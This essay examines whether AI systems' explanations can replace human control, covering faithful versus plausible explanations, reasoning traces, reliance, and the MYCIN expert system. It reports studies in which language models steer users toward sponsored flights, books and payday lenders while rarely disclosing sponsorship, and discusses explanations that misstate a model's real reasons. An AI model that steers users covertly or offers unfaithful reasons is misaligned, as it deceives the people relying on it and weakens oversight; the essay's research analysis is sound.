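# Can an AI System's Explanations Replace Control with Understanding?

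## What it means to ask an AI system for its reasons

AI systems that give advice increasingly give reasons for it. A bank's system, for example, may recommend refusing a loan and add a few sentences about the applicant's finances. An *explanation* here is any text or image that a system offers as the reason for its answer, whether or not the reason is accurate. Researchers disagree about how useful these explanations are. Some think they let people understand a system well enough to correct it, which could replace some of the rules, audits and vetoes used now. Others think they mostly make the system look transparent.

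Suppose a loan officer submits an application to a language model (an AI system, such as GPT-4 or Claude, trained on text to produce text). The model advises against the loan and adds that the applicant's debt payments take up 45 per cent of her income, that she has held her present job for five months, and that borrowers in that position fall behind on repayments more often than most. Even if all three statements are true, it is unclear whether they describe what led the model to its advice.

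### Cause, justification, reassurance

The sentences could be a record of what caused the output. In that case the debt and the new job moved the model towards refusal, and an application with less debt and a longer job history would have led to different advice. An officer could then check both facts, find out that the five months followed ten years with another firm in the same trade, and expect a corrected application to get a different result. But the same three sentences, word for word, could accompany advice that had another cause, such as the applicant's postcode, which the model had learned to associate with default.

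The reasons an AI system gives could also be a justification, meaning a case for its advice. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) say that explanations describe how a decision came about, while justifications give reasons that aim to make it acceptable. *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to the computer scientist William Swartout, who in 1983 separated explaining what a program does from justifying why that behaviour is appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer, and motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts.

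An AI system can give good advice for bad reasons. Even if the system recommended refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, the applicant's debt may still be an excellent reason to refuse. The loan officer would then be right to refuse this loan but wrong to conclude that the system is sound, because it could also recommend refusing an applicant from the same postcode who has no debts.

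Or the sentences could be a reassurance, making the officer more comfortable with the advice without adding any grounds for it. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) cites social psychology research in which extra information made a request more persuasive even when it was irrelevant to the request. An accurate record can reassure too, since reassurance is an effect on the reader. It becomes a problem when the text does nothing else. If the model had advised approval, it could have produced three equally smooth sentences about the applicant's steady earnings.

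### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *faithful explanation* names what actually produced the answer. A *plausible explanation* is one that a reader finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that the confusion was dangerous. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge's belief in it has legal consequences.

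Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, so a reader's verdict measures only how plausible it is. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly rests. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlighting than without it, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with any answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models pushes their explanations towards plausibility.

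Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into four requirements, and the loan shows what each one demands.

- *Causal relevance*: every stated step matters. If someone could reverse the sentence about the job in the model's reasoning and still get a refusal, that sentence is idle.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning. It fails if the postcode decided the case and the talk of debt came along afterwards.
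- *Completeness*: the explanation discloses every critical factor. It fails if debt and postcode both counted and only debt appears.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the proper standards, logical or legal.

Soundness fits awkwardly in this list. Barez and colleagues call the four jointly necessary, but they also grant that a faithful explanation need not be sound, since the model may itself have reasoned badly. The concession seems right. If the model refused the loan because of a crude error, a faithful explanation would reveal that error, which is what the officer most needs to know.

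People disagree about how complete an explanation must be. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation in words compresses whatever went on in the model, so it is unreasonable to expect it to include every influence, and one that leaves something out may be incomplete rather than false. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and asked for degrees of it, so that one could say when an explanation is faithful enough for a given task. This is sensible, but somebody still has to know which omissions matter, and they can't learn that from the explanation itself. The officer loses nothing if the explanation omits some faint influence of the applicant's phrasing, but if it omits the postcode, the officer loses the one fact that would have changed what to do next.

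### One process for the answer and for the reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far, and software picks one and adds it to the text. The model produces a sentence like "I advise against this loan" this way. If the loan officer then asks why, the question and the earlier advice become part of the text, and the same process continues. The result is an *after-the-fact explanation*, one that the model generates after it has already given its answer. The process doesn't require the network to check what happened inside it when it produced the advice. It only requires a likely continuation of the text. A likely answer to "why did you refuse?" resembles what people write about refused loans, so it would mention debt and job history whether or not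 they had affected the advice.

Many current language models also write text before they answer, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. A trace is more likely to be a record of how the model reached its answer than an after-the-fact explanation is, because the network computes the answer partly from the trace, so the trace can be among the causes. It may not be the only cause, since the postcode is still in the application and the network can draw on it directly even when the trace is about debt.

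Researchers often overlook this gap. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that work with reasoning traces and used GPT-4o to sort them by how much they relied on the trace. In 217 of them, a method or a safety claim depended on reading the trace as an account of the model's internal computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are estimates because a language model sorted the papers from excerpts.

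The officer may never see the trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, no setting returns the raw trace. Developers get at most a summary written by a different model, and many Claude models return no text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the raw trace is hidden and a summary is available on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted version of the reasoning with an optional summary. Some models do expose the raw trace, including the family covered in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. With most commercial systems, though, the three sentences in front of the officer may be one model's summary of another model's text. That summary may misrepresent the trace, which may itself misrepresent the computation.

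### Reliance, and two kinds of control

What the officer does matters most to the applicant. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means following advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right. These are all behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, so how much a person relies on a system can differ from how much they trust it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system they trust little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional.

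Some arithmetic shows why the definition has two halves. Let the system be right about 80 applications in 100. An officer who always follows it makes 80 correct decisions, possibly more than the officer would make alone, and overrelies 20 times. A warier officer who overrules the system in 20 cases picked at random will on average overrule 16 pieces of good advice and 4 of bad, and ends up with 68 correct decisions. Wariness alone makes things worse. The officer needs some way of telling which 20 are the bad ones, and many people hope that explanations will supply it. (Whether they can depends partly on when an adviser's reasons justify trust at all.)

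"Control" has two opposing senses here. One is a person's power to check a system's advice, refuse it, or change how the system works. Adenuga (2024), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, discusses this as agency and includes among its forms a veto and the collective contesting of decisions. The other is the influence that a system, or the company that owns it, has over a person. A bank that wants fewer risky loans can order its officers to refuse more of them, or it can avoid the need for an order by giving them a system whose reasons for refusing are very persuasive. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) addresses this kind of influence when it classes plausibility as an incentive of whoever does the explaining and calls its pursuit an ethical issue.

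People can also feel in control without having the power to change anything. Adenuga calls this illusory agency and thinks it may be helpful where little is at stake, as in training exercises, because research has found that the illusion of control brings some of the same benefits as real control, including satisfaction. At the bank, a box marked "tell us why you disagree" that was connected to nothing might leave the officers happier with a system they cannot affect, and the problem would not show up in a survey of their satisfaction.

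Understanding the system would help the officer direct the power they already have. An officer who has a veto but doesn't know what drives the advice can only veto on a hunch. An officer who understands the system can say which fact would have changed the result, predict its advice on the next applicant, and tell the bank what to repair. But understanding doesn't supply the power itself. Someone can know that the postcode drives the refusals and still have no authority to override them.

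Influence over the officer would also remain, but it would have to pass through the officer's judgement, as reasons the officer can weigh and reject. The officer could influence the advice by giving reasons too. If the officer replies that the five months followed ten years in the same trade, the system would either change its advice because of that fact or give a reason why the fact makes no difference. Changing the advice because the officer sounded annoyed would not be a response to reasons.

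### The hopeful answer and the sceptical answer

The hopeful answer starts from how people explain their decisions. They give reasons that make sense of what they did, without reporting on their neurons. Others question those reasons, and on this basis people work together and correct one another. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) applies this point to language models, arguing that the complaint that they cannot explain themselves confuses explaining with tracing a mechanism, which no human speaker does either. Meske and colleagues add that users often don't want the mechanism. A clinician who reads that age contributed +0.12 to a suggested dose, and kidney function +0.15, learns something about the algorithm but very little about the patient. Meske and colleagues would have AI systems answer the question "Why does this make sense?" and would prioritize plausibility in context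 over fidelity to the computation, while keeping technical methods for audits.

There is also some evidence that models can report on causes. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on the choices of 100 fictional characters, each choosing between two options of the same kind, such as two flats or two refrigerators. Each character's choices were determined by random weights on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the training text never stated the weights. The researchers then asked the model, in fresh conversations, how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Its reports correlated with the weights it actually used at r = .54. The correlation was only .10 for the original model, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. Training the model to report accurately on half of the characters raised the correlation for the other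 half to .74. A lending model that could report in this way that it gives postcode more weight than income would give the officer a record of the cause.

Sarkar gives the bluntest sceptical answer. When a language model is asked to explain its advice, it produces the explanation in another run. That run has no access to the parameters, activations or training data behind the advice, so the explanation can reflect them only by luck. It is therefore more output of the kind that needed explaining. Sarkar considers even "justification" too generous and proposes "exoplanation" for text that has the form of an explanation but stands outside the thing it explains. His cautionary example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with precedents invented by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. On this view, a language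 model's reasons give no ground for loosening control. They are one more thing to check, and their fluency makes people less inclined to check. Presenting them as explanations to people who expect real ones would, for Sarkar, be a dark pattern, an interface design that tricks its users.

The argument assumes that the second run has no access to what produced the first. This is an empirical claim, and the results of Plunkett and colleagues count against the idea that there is no access at all. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) credits their experiment with strong controls but notes, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the model may be drawing on stored knowledge of its own habits rather than observing a decision as it happens. It concludes that nobody has yet shown that language models monitor their internal states. The officer might not mind where the knowledge comes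 from, provided it is accurate, but its accuracy is limited. A correlation of .54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the real weights unaccounted for, and .74 still leaves 45 per cent. Without such special training, models often give reasons that differ from those behind their decisions.

Sarkar would keep the three sentences, but he would have the system state that it cannot explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer to help the user think. The loan officer would still read about debt and a new job, probably with a counter-argument about the ten years before it, and would know that none of this described how the refusal came about.

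## When an adviser's reasons justify trust

### A recommendation with a commission behind it

A client asks a financial adviser where to invest £50,000. The adviser recommends a fund and says, truthfully, that it holds shares in 1,500 companies, has done better than most similar funds over five years, and charges 0.9 per cent a year. He doesn't mention that the fund's manager pays him a commission on every sale, or that a very similar fund charges 0.2 per cent, which would save the client £350 a year.

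His reasons are still useful to her. She can check them, because the fund publishes its charges, and he will have to answer for them if the charge turns out to be 1.5 per cent. She can also respond to them. If she says that she will need the money in two years, a good adviser would suggest something safer than shares.

She can't tell from any of this why he chose this fund over the cheaper one. He could probably have found three true statements in favour of any fund that paid him. People often misreport their own reasons without lying, and he may believe that the five-year record persuaded him. Checking each statement won't expose the commission, because he left it out.

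Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, counts people who hide their conflicts of interest among deceivers, alongside card cheats and plagiarists. She argues that reasonable trust requires information about both a proposal and whoever makes it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says that information about the proposer should cover honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. The adviser's reasons are decent evidence that he knows the market, but they reveal almost nothing about his motivation. To judge his motivation, the client needs indirect evidence, such as an audit or a rule that makes advisers declare their commissions.

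### Chatbots with sponsors

A language model can give advice under the same conflict of interest. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what models recommend when the company deploying them gains from one of the answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated those experiments on twelve models. In one experiment, the model was instructed to act as a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines, and a user asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700. Ten models with publicly available parameters recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53 per cent. In another experiment, the user asked to book the unsponsored flight. When models brought up the sponsored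 one anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly about 70 per cent of the time.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied how people respond to such advice. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book, either from a search page or by talking to one of five recent language models. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When the search page listed those books first, 22.4 per cent of readers chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent when the researchers instructed the model to promote them. Only 22.3 per cent of the latter group reported noticing any bias.

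The models praised the sponsored books and undersold the others. Readers were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the model hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but the underselling resembles the adviser's silence about the cheaper fund. The models rarely made things up, so a reader who looked for false statements would have missed much of the steering.

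These experiments show what a sponsor could get from a model, which may be more than sponsors get now. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that the ads OpenAI is testing in ChatGPT may appear below the response, and that Anthropic says advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. Users cannot easily confirm either point from the answers alone.

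### Four conditions

The client wants several things from her adviser's reasons, and each has a different condition. She needs faithful reasons to find out about the commission, and she needs to be able to check the figure for the charge in order to rely on it. Since she can't check everything, she also needs reasons that raise her trust more when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Finally, her objections must be able to change what the adviser does, so that she gets advice that fits her circumstances. An AI adviser can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so whether its reasons are good enough depends on what a person wants them for.

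Someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion is true often doesn't need the explanation to be faithful. Suppose a system answers that 8,633 is not prime because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Anyone can confirm the claim by doing the multiplication, even if the system found the factors by luck or copied them from a table. O'Neill remarks that people don't need to trust where they have proofs. But this proof gives little reason to believe the system about the next number.

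Most advice doesn't come with a proof. The client can confirm every fact about the fund and still be wrong to buy it, because recommending one fund implies a comparison with all the others, which the adviser never made. The travel assistant's advice lacks the same comparison, and Maier and colleagues found that users can get better advice by asking for it. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in the ten open models and from 53 per cent to zero in the two from OpenAI. The user still learned nothing about the sponsor.

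Detecting bias from an explanation does require the explanation to be faithful, since the loan applicant's debts can be real even if her postcode decided the case. Repeated testing can also reveal bias. Maier and colleagues ran 100 trials per model and counted how often the models preferred certain airlines, without asking them why. A bank could likewise submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. But a single applicant or loan officer, who depends most on the explanation, can't run such a test.

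Faithful reasons may also fail to protect the person who reads them. Salvi and colleagues warned some readers that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group 55.5 per cent still chose a promoted book, a drop from 61.2 per cent that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that readers noticed the label but did not come to see the model's arguments as persuasion. A label also provides no comparison, so a client who hears about the commission still doesn't know that the cheaper fund exists.

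For someone who has to decide quickly whether to follow advice, the most useful property is that the reasons are more convincing when the advice is right. Take a system that is right about 80 loan applications in 100, and suppose that its explanations convince the officer 90 per cent of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. After reading a convincing explanation, the officer should still put the chance that the advice is right at 80 per cent. Now suppose that explanations of wrong advice convince the officer only 45 per cent of the time. In 100 applications there will be 72 convincing explanations of right advice and 9 of wrong advice, so a convincing explanation raises the chance to 72 in 81, or 89 per cent. An unconvincing one lowers it to 8 in 19, or 42 per cent, which is a good reason to look again. In general,

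odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of a convincing explanation if the advice is right ÷ chance of one if it is wrong).

Only that ratio matters. If a developer made the explanations convincing 99 per cent of the time in both cases, the officer would be more confident but no better informed. The explanations don't strictly need to be faithful here either, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system shows.

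The book experiment breaks this condition by design. For each request, the software found the five best matches and sponsored one of them at random, so the warmth of the model's recommendation was unrelated to which book suited the reader best. The harm may have been small. Readers in every group chose to keep their book rather than take a dollar at similar rates, and most who kept it still did so after learning about the sponsorship. With a loan or a medicine, the same failure could do much more harm.

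The remaining question is whether a user's objection can change the recommendation. Baber, a University of Birmingham researcher who studies how people work with AI systems, argues that explanation should be a conversation about the question "why are you telling me that?" Atf and Lewis, of Ontario Tech University, describe a classification that runs from explanations the system just delivers, to answers to a single question, to exchanges in which the user can follow up. A language model can easily hold such an exchange because it produces a reply to any objection, but the reply proves little. The test is whether the recommendation changes when the objection is good and stays the same when it is bad. A model that gives way to every complaint fails this test, and so does one that never gives way.

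Even a successful objection may change only one conversation. The traveller who asks for a table gets the cheaper flight, but the model's instructions stay the same, and the next traveller may pay double because they don't think to ask. Asking is enough for the first traveller, but a regulator needs a way to change the instructions. In some cases, objecting looks like a weak remedy even for the individual user. When the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was in financial distress, the two OpenAI models promoted such a lender in all 200 trials and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues think that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this, and that developers have to train models not to do it.

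### Reasons and the person who takes the blame

Some people want explanations so that someone can take responsibility for a decision made with AI. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a manager, Herbert, who hires staff with the help of an AI system. He ranks April, a Black applicant, among the top three, but the system doesn't. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden biases. It may have marked April down for her race and gender, or it may have taken account of something he missed, such as that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, and he rejects her.

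Baum and colleagues rely on the common philosophical view that people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If the system was biased, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. The developers may have had no way of foreseeing it either. The result is a responsibility gap, a wrong for which nobody is to blame. Baum and colleagues want to close this gap because the prospect of blame makes people careful and because April deserves to be able to hold someone to account. They therefore argue that a human should make the final decision and needs the system's reasons to do so. Herbert could then compare those reasons with his own and find out whether he and the system disagree about the facts or about how the facts bear on the decision.

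This requires a fairly detailed explanation. In one version of the story, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. Herbert might read that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the system had just stopped counting Yale in her favour or had also counted the bribe against her, and he might agree with only one of these. Baum and colleagues therefore ask for an explanation that gives the role and weight of each important fact.

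Herbert can sensibly defer to the system without being given reasons if he knows that it has been right more often than he has. His choice would then not be arbitrary, contrary to one premise of the argument. Baum and colleagues concede this but reply that the two records may be equally good or hard to establish. Their reply is strong for hiring, where a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. A good record also doesn't solve the original problem, because Herbert could defer to a system that is usually right and still not know that this particular rejection is discriminatory.

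The argument also depends on the explanation being faithful, and it is weaker on this point. Baum and colleagues want the information that actually contributed to the recommendation and rule out "confabulations". But they grant that nobody can simply read reasons off a neural network, so they propose building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations on similar cases and reporting that system's reasons. If the real system marks down April's neighbourhood, and nearly all the similar applicants from there went to the same college, a simpler system that marked down the college would match it almost perfectly, and Herbert would read the wrong reason. Testing both systems on invented applicants who went to that college but live elsewhere would expose the difference, so matching recommendations are good evidence of a faithful explanation only if someone has run such tests.

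Herbert must also recognise bad reasons. A faithful explanation might list April's college, hobbies and postcode without mentioning race. Baum and colleagues expect a manager who knows about biased systems to become suspicious and compare April with similar candidates, though they admit that explanations can't guarantee this.

If the explanation is unfaithful, their own condition implies that Herbert isn't responsible for the discrimination, because he was still in no position to know about it. The gap is as wide as before but harder to see, because the company can now point to a manager who saw the system's reasons and approved the rejection. Atf and Lewis report a related worry from other researchers, that explanations can make users seem in control and shift blame to them from the designers. So giving reasons can help a person bear responsibility, but only if the reasons are faithful and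 the person has the time, knowledge and authority to act on them. Baum and colleagues accept that some decisions, such as those of a self-driving car in an emergency, leave no time for this.

### Scrutiny and trust

Atf and Lewis also describe a conflict between explanation and trust. Explanations encourage people to assess a system critically, whereas fully trusting it means not constantly doubting it. A client who demands and verifies reasons for every recommendation hardly trusts her adviser, and if she does trust him, she may not read the reasons he gives.

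Checking an adviser's reasons and trusting him would conflict if both had to happen at the same time, but the checking can come first. O'Neill holds that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry. People ask a few questions and begin to place some trust, which they then "revise, extend or reduce" as they see how the other performs. A client who closely examined her adviser's explanations for his first ten recommendations, and confirmed that nobody pays him a commission, has grounds for accepting the eleventh without checking it.

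The amount of earlier scrutiny a client needs depends on how much error the client can accept. If an adviser is wrong one time in ten, the chance that thirty independent checks find no mistake is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent, so thirty clean checks are good evidence that he does better than that. But an adviser who is wrong one time in a hundred would pass all thirty 74 per cent of the time, so thirty checks are too few if his rare mistakes are ruinous.

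The purpose of the scrutiny also matters. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust enforcement, which produces trust by presenting selected information, from trust empowerment, which gives people all the information they need to decide for themselves. The fund adviser practised trust enforcement with true statements. But simply providing more information isn't the remedy. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), O'Neill points out that published information is often useless to people who lack the time or knowledge to assess it. Her aim is both well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, and reasons that can only increase trust don't serve that aim.

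Past scrutiny also goes out of date, and users of AI systems may not notice when it does. When Maier and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it recommended the sponsored flight in 45 per cent of trials, while earlier results from Wu and colleagues implied about 71 per cent. Maier and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that the name "GPT-4o" covers several versions of the model and that OpenAI had changed its training in the meantime. That change was for the better, but the next one may not be, so an officer who relies on last year's checks needs to know when the model behind the name has changed.

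## MYCIN, a medical program whose explanations came from its own rules

Users of a commercial language model can't see what has changed inside it, but some earlier AI advisers worked from instructions that people could read. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before a laboratory has identified the bacterium, so MYCIN had to work out which bacteria were likely and which drugs would work against them. It was an *expert system*, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, and it explained its advice by showing the rules it was using.

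### One consultation

Each rule had a premise and a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives Rule 009 as an example. If an organism is gram-negative (one of two results of a standard dye test) and has the round shape called coccus, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a *certainty factor*, meaning how strongly the conclusion follows if the premise is definitely true.

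MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, by trying the rules that could achieve it. When a rule's premise depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal with rules of its own. The program prompted the doctor for facts that only the doctor could supply.

In the consultation that Scott and colleagues describe, MYCIN had to identify a bacterium from a patient's blood. Rule 009 didn't apply because the bacterium was rod-shaped. Rule 003 could identify it but required its category, the wider group it belonged to. Rule 037 could determine the category but required knowing whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could determine that, so it became the program's fifteenth question.

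When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor typed WHY instead of answering. MYCIN displayed Rule 037, with the facts of the case filled in. The organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up a level to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see where a fact had come from. MYCIN cited Rule 027 for the organism's oxygen needs, and for the gram-negative result it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

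The researchers had built every MYCIN rule from about 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so software could translate the current rule into a sentence and the program didn't have to compose a reason. The WHY command began as a debugging tool. As the team recalled in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, whose doctoral work produced MYCIN, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a doctor.

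Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. For streptococcus, it cited the only rule that could have led to that conclusion and explained that the rule did not apply because it required the organism to be a coccus.

The guarantee of faithfulness covered MYCIN's rules but not its procedure for selecting them. Explanations of that procedure came from separate code, in which the programmers had written their own knowledge of how it worked. If they had changed the procedure without updating that code, the explanations would have described the old one.

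### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that Rule 037 applies and that all its conditions are certain except the one about oxygen, which has a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN gave a premise the certainty of its weakest condition and multiplied that by the rule's own factor, so the rule supports Enterobacteriaceae at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now suppose that a second rule, whose conditions are all certain, supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. For two positive factors *x* and *y*, the combined certainty is

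*x* + *y* × (1 − *x*) = 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

The second rule closes half of the gap that the first one left, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

A doctor could inspect these sums. In another example from Scott and colleagues, the doctor had entered a suspicion of *E. coli* at 0.3, and three rules raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. The display showed that part of the final score came from the doctor's own guess. Without that guess, the three rules would have produced a score of only about 0.63. The scores weren't probabilities, since the same organism scored 0.74 for *E. coli*, 0.7 for *Bacteroides* and 0.4 for *Klebsiella*, which add up to more than 1.

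### TEIRESIAS, and correcting a wrong conclusion

Randall Davis wrote a companion program, TEIRESIAS, so that a medical expert could correct MYCIN without knowing how to program. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session. MYCIN had concluded that a patient's infection was caused by *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were missing.

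TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the wrong answer, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* when the category of certain rod-shaped bacteria is unknown. The expert approved the rule but objected that the category should have been known, because the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have established this and marked the condition that made each one fail. The expert judged that both rules were correct and should have failed, so a rule was missing.

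He typed in a rule that if the infection was in the bloodstream and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there was evidence of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misread this as four conditions and displayed its version, which he corrected. It also reported that most similar rules included a condition on where the organism entered the body, and he accepted an extra condition about the gut. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, the results no longer included *Pseudomonas* and now included the two missing bacteria. The new rule corrected these three errors because identifying the category blocked Rule 184 and let another rule succeed.

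The expert could also have rejected an existing rule at any step and supplied a correction. Either way, understanding gave him control, because the explanation identified something he could change. The change would also apply to later patients, whereas a traveller who argues with a sponsored chatbot usually changes only that conversation.

The demonstration was an easy case. Davis had planted the error by deleting a rule, and the expert in the session log is "Dr. Davis". The demonstration shows that this kind of repair was possible, but not that a hospital doctor could have made it. Davis thought the method best suited to the later stages of building a system, when only a few rules are missing. He also admitted that he had only briefly considered how a new rule affects the rest of the collection. Rerunning one patient's case doesn't test whether the new rule gives bad advice about another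 patient.

### The blind evaluation

Being able to inspect advice is of limited use if the advice is poor. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions with those of doctors. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The selection had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous cases. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a junior doctor) and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. Together with MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, this gave ten prescriptions for each case.

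Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
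|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 each (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Ten cases are too few to conclude more than that it prescribed about as well as the specialists. It was also more selective than the patients' own doctors, who had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

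The 65 per cent partly reflects disagreement among the raters. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A doctor facing such disagreement would want to know the reasons on each side, but the study tested only MYCIN's choice of treatment, not its explanations. Yu and colleagues also left open whether practising doctors would accept the program and whether it would improve patient care.

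### Clancey's criticism

When the Stanford group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for a system they would accept. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. When he tried to teach with MYCIN's explanations, he found how much was missing from them. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reported his surprise at how little they could help a student.

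One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. If the program withheld the drug from a six-year-old, this rule was the cause, so displaying it was a faithful explanation. But the rule omitted the medical reason, which is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A student who sees only the rule can't judge whether to break it for a child with a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat. Wallis and Shortliffe noted a similar gap in a rule that pairs two antibiotics without mentioning that they reinforce each other.

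A displayed rule could even mislead. Some rules required a patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. Alcoholism makes certain kinds of meningitis more likely, but the age condition was there only because whoever wrote the rules assumed that children aren't alcoholics. A student who saw both conditions could reasonably conclude that being an adult was a risk factor too. The certainty factors could mislead in a similar way, because they often mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. The order of the questions often had no medical reason. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids because somebody had entered that rule first.

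Clancey found that doctors who follow a rule often can't say why it is correct, or can do so only slowly and tentatively. They skip the intermediate steps because those steps are the same for nearly every patient. Another specialist could fill them in, but Yu and colleagues hoped that MYCIN would help doctors with little experience of these infections, who were less likely to know the missing steps.

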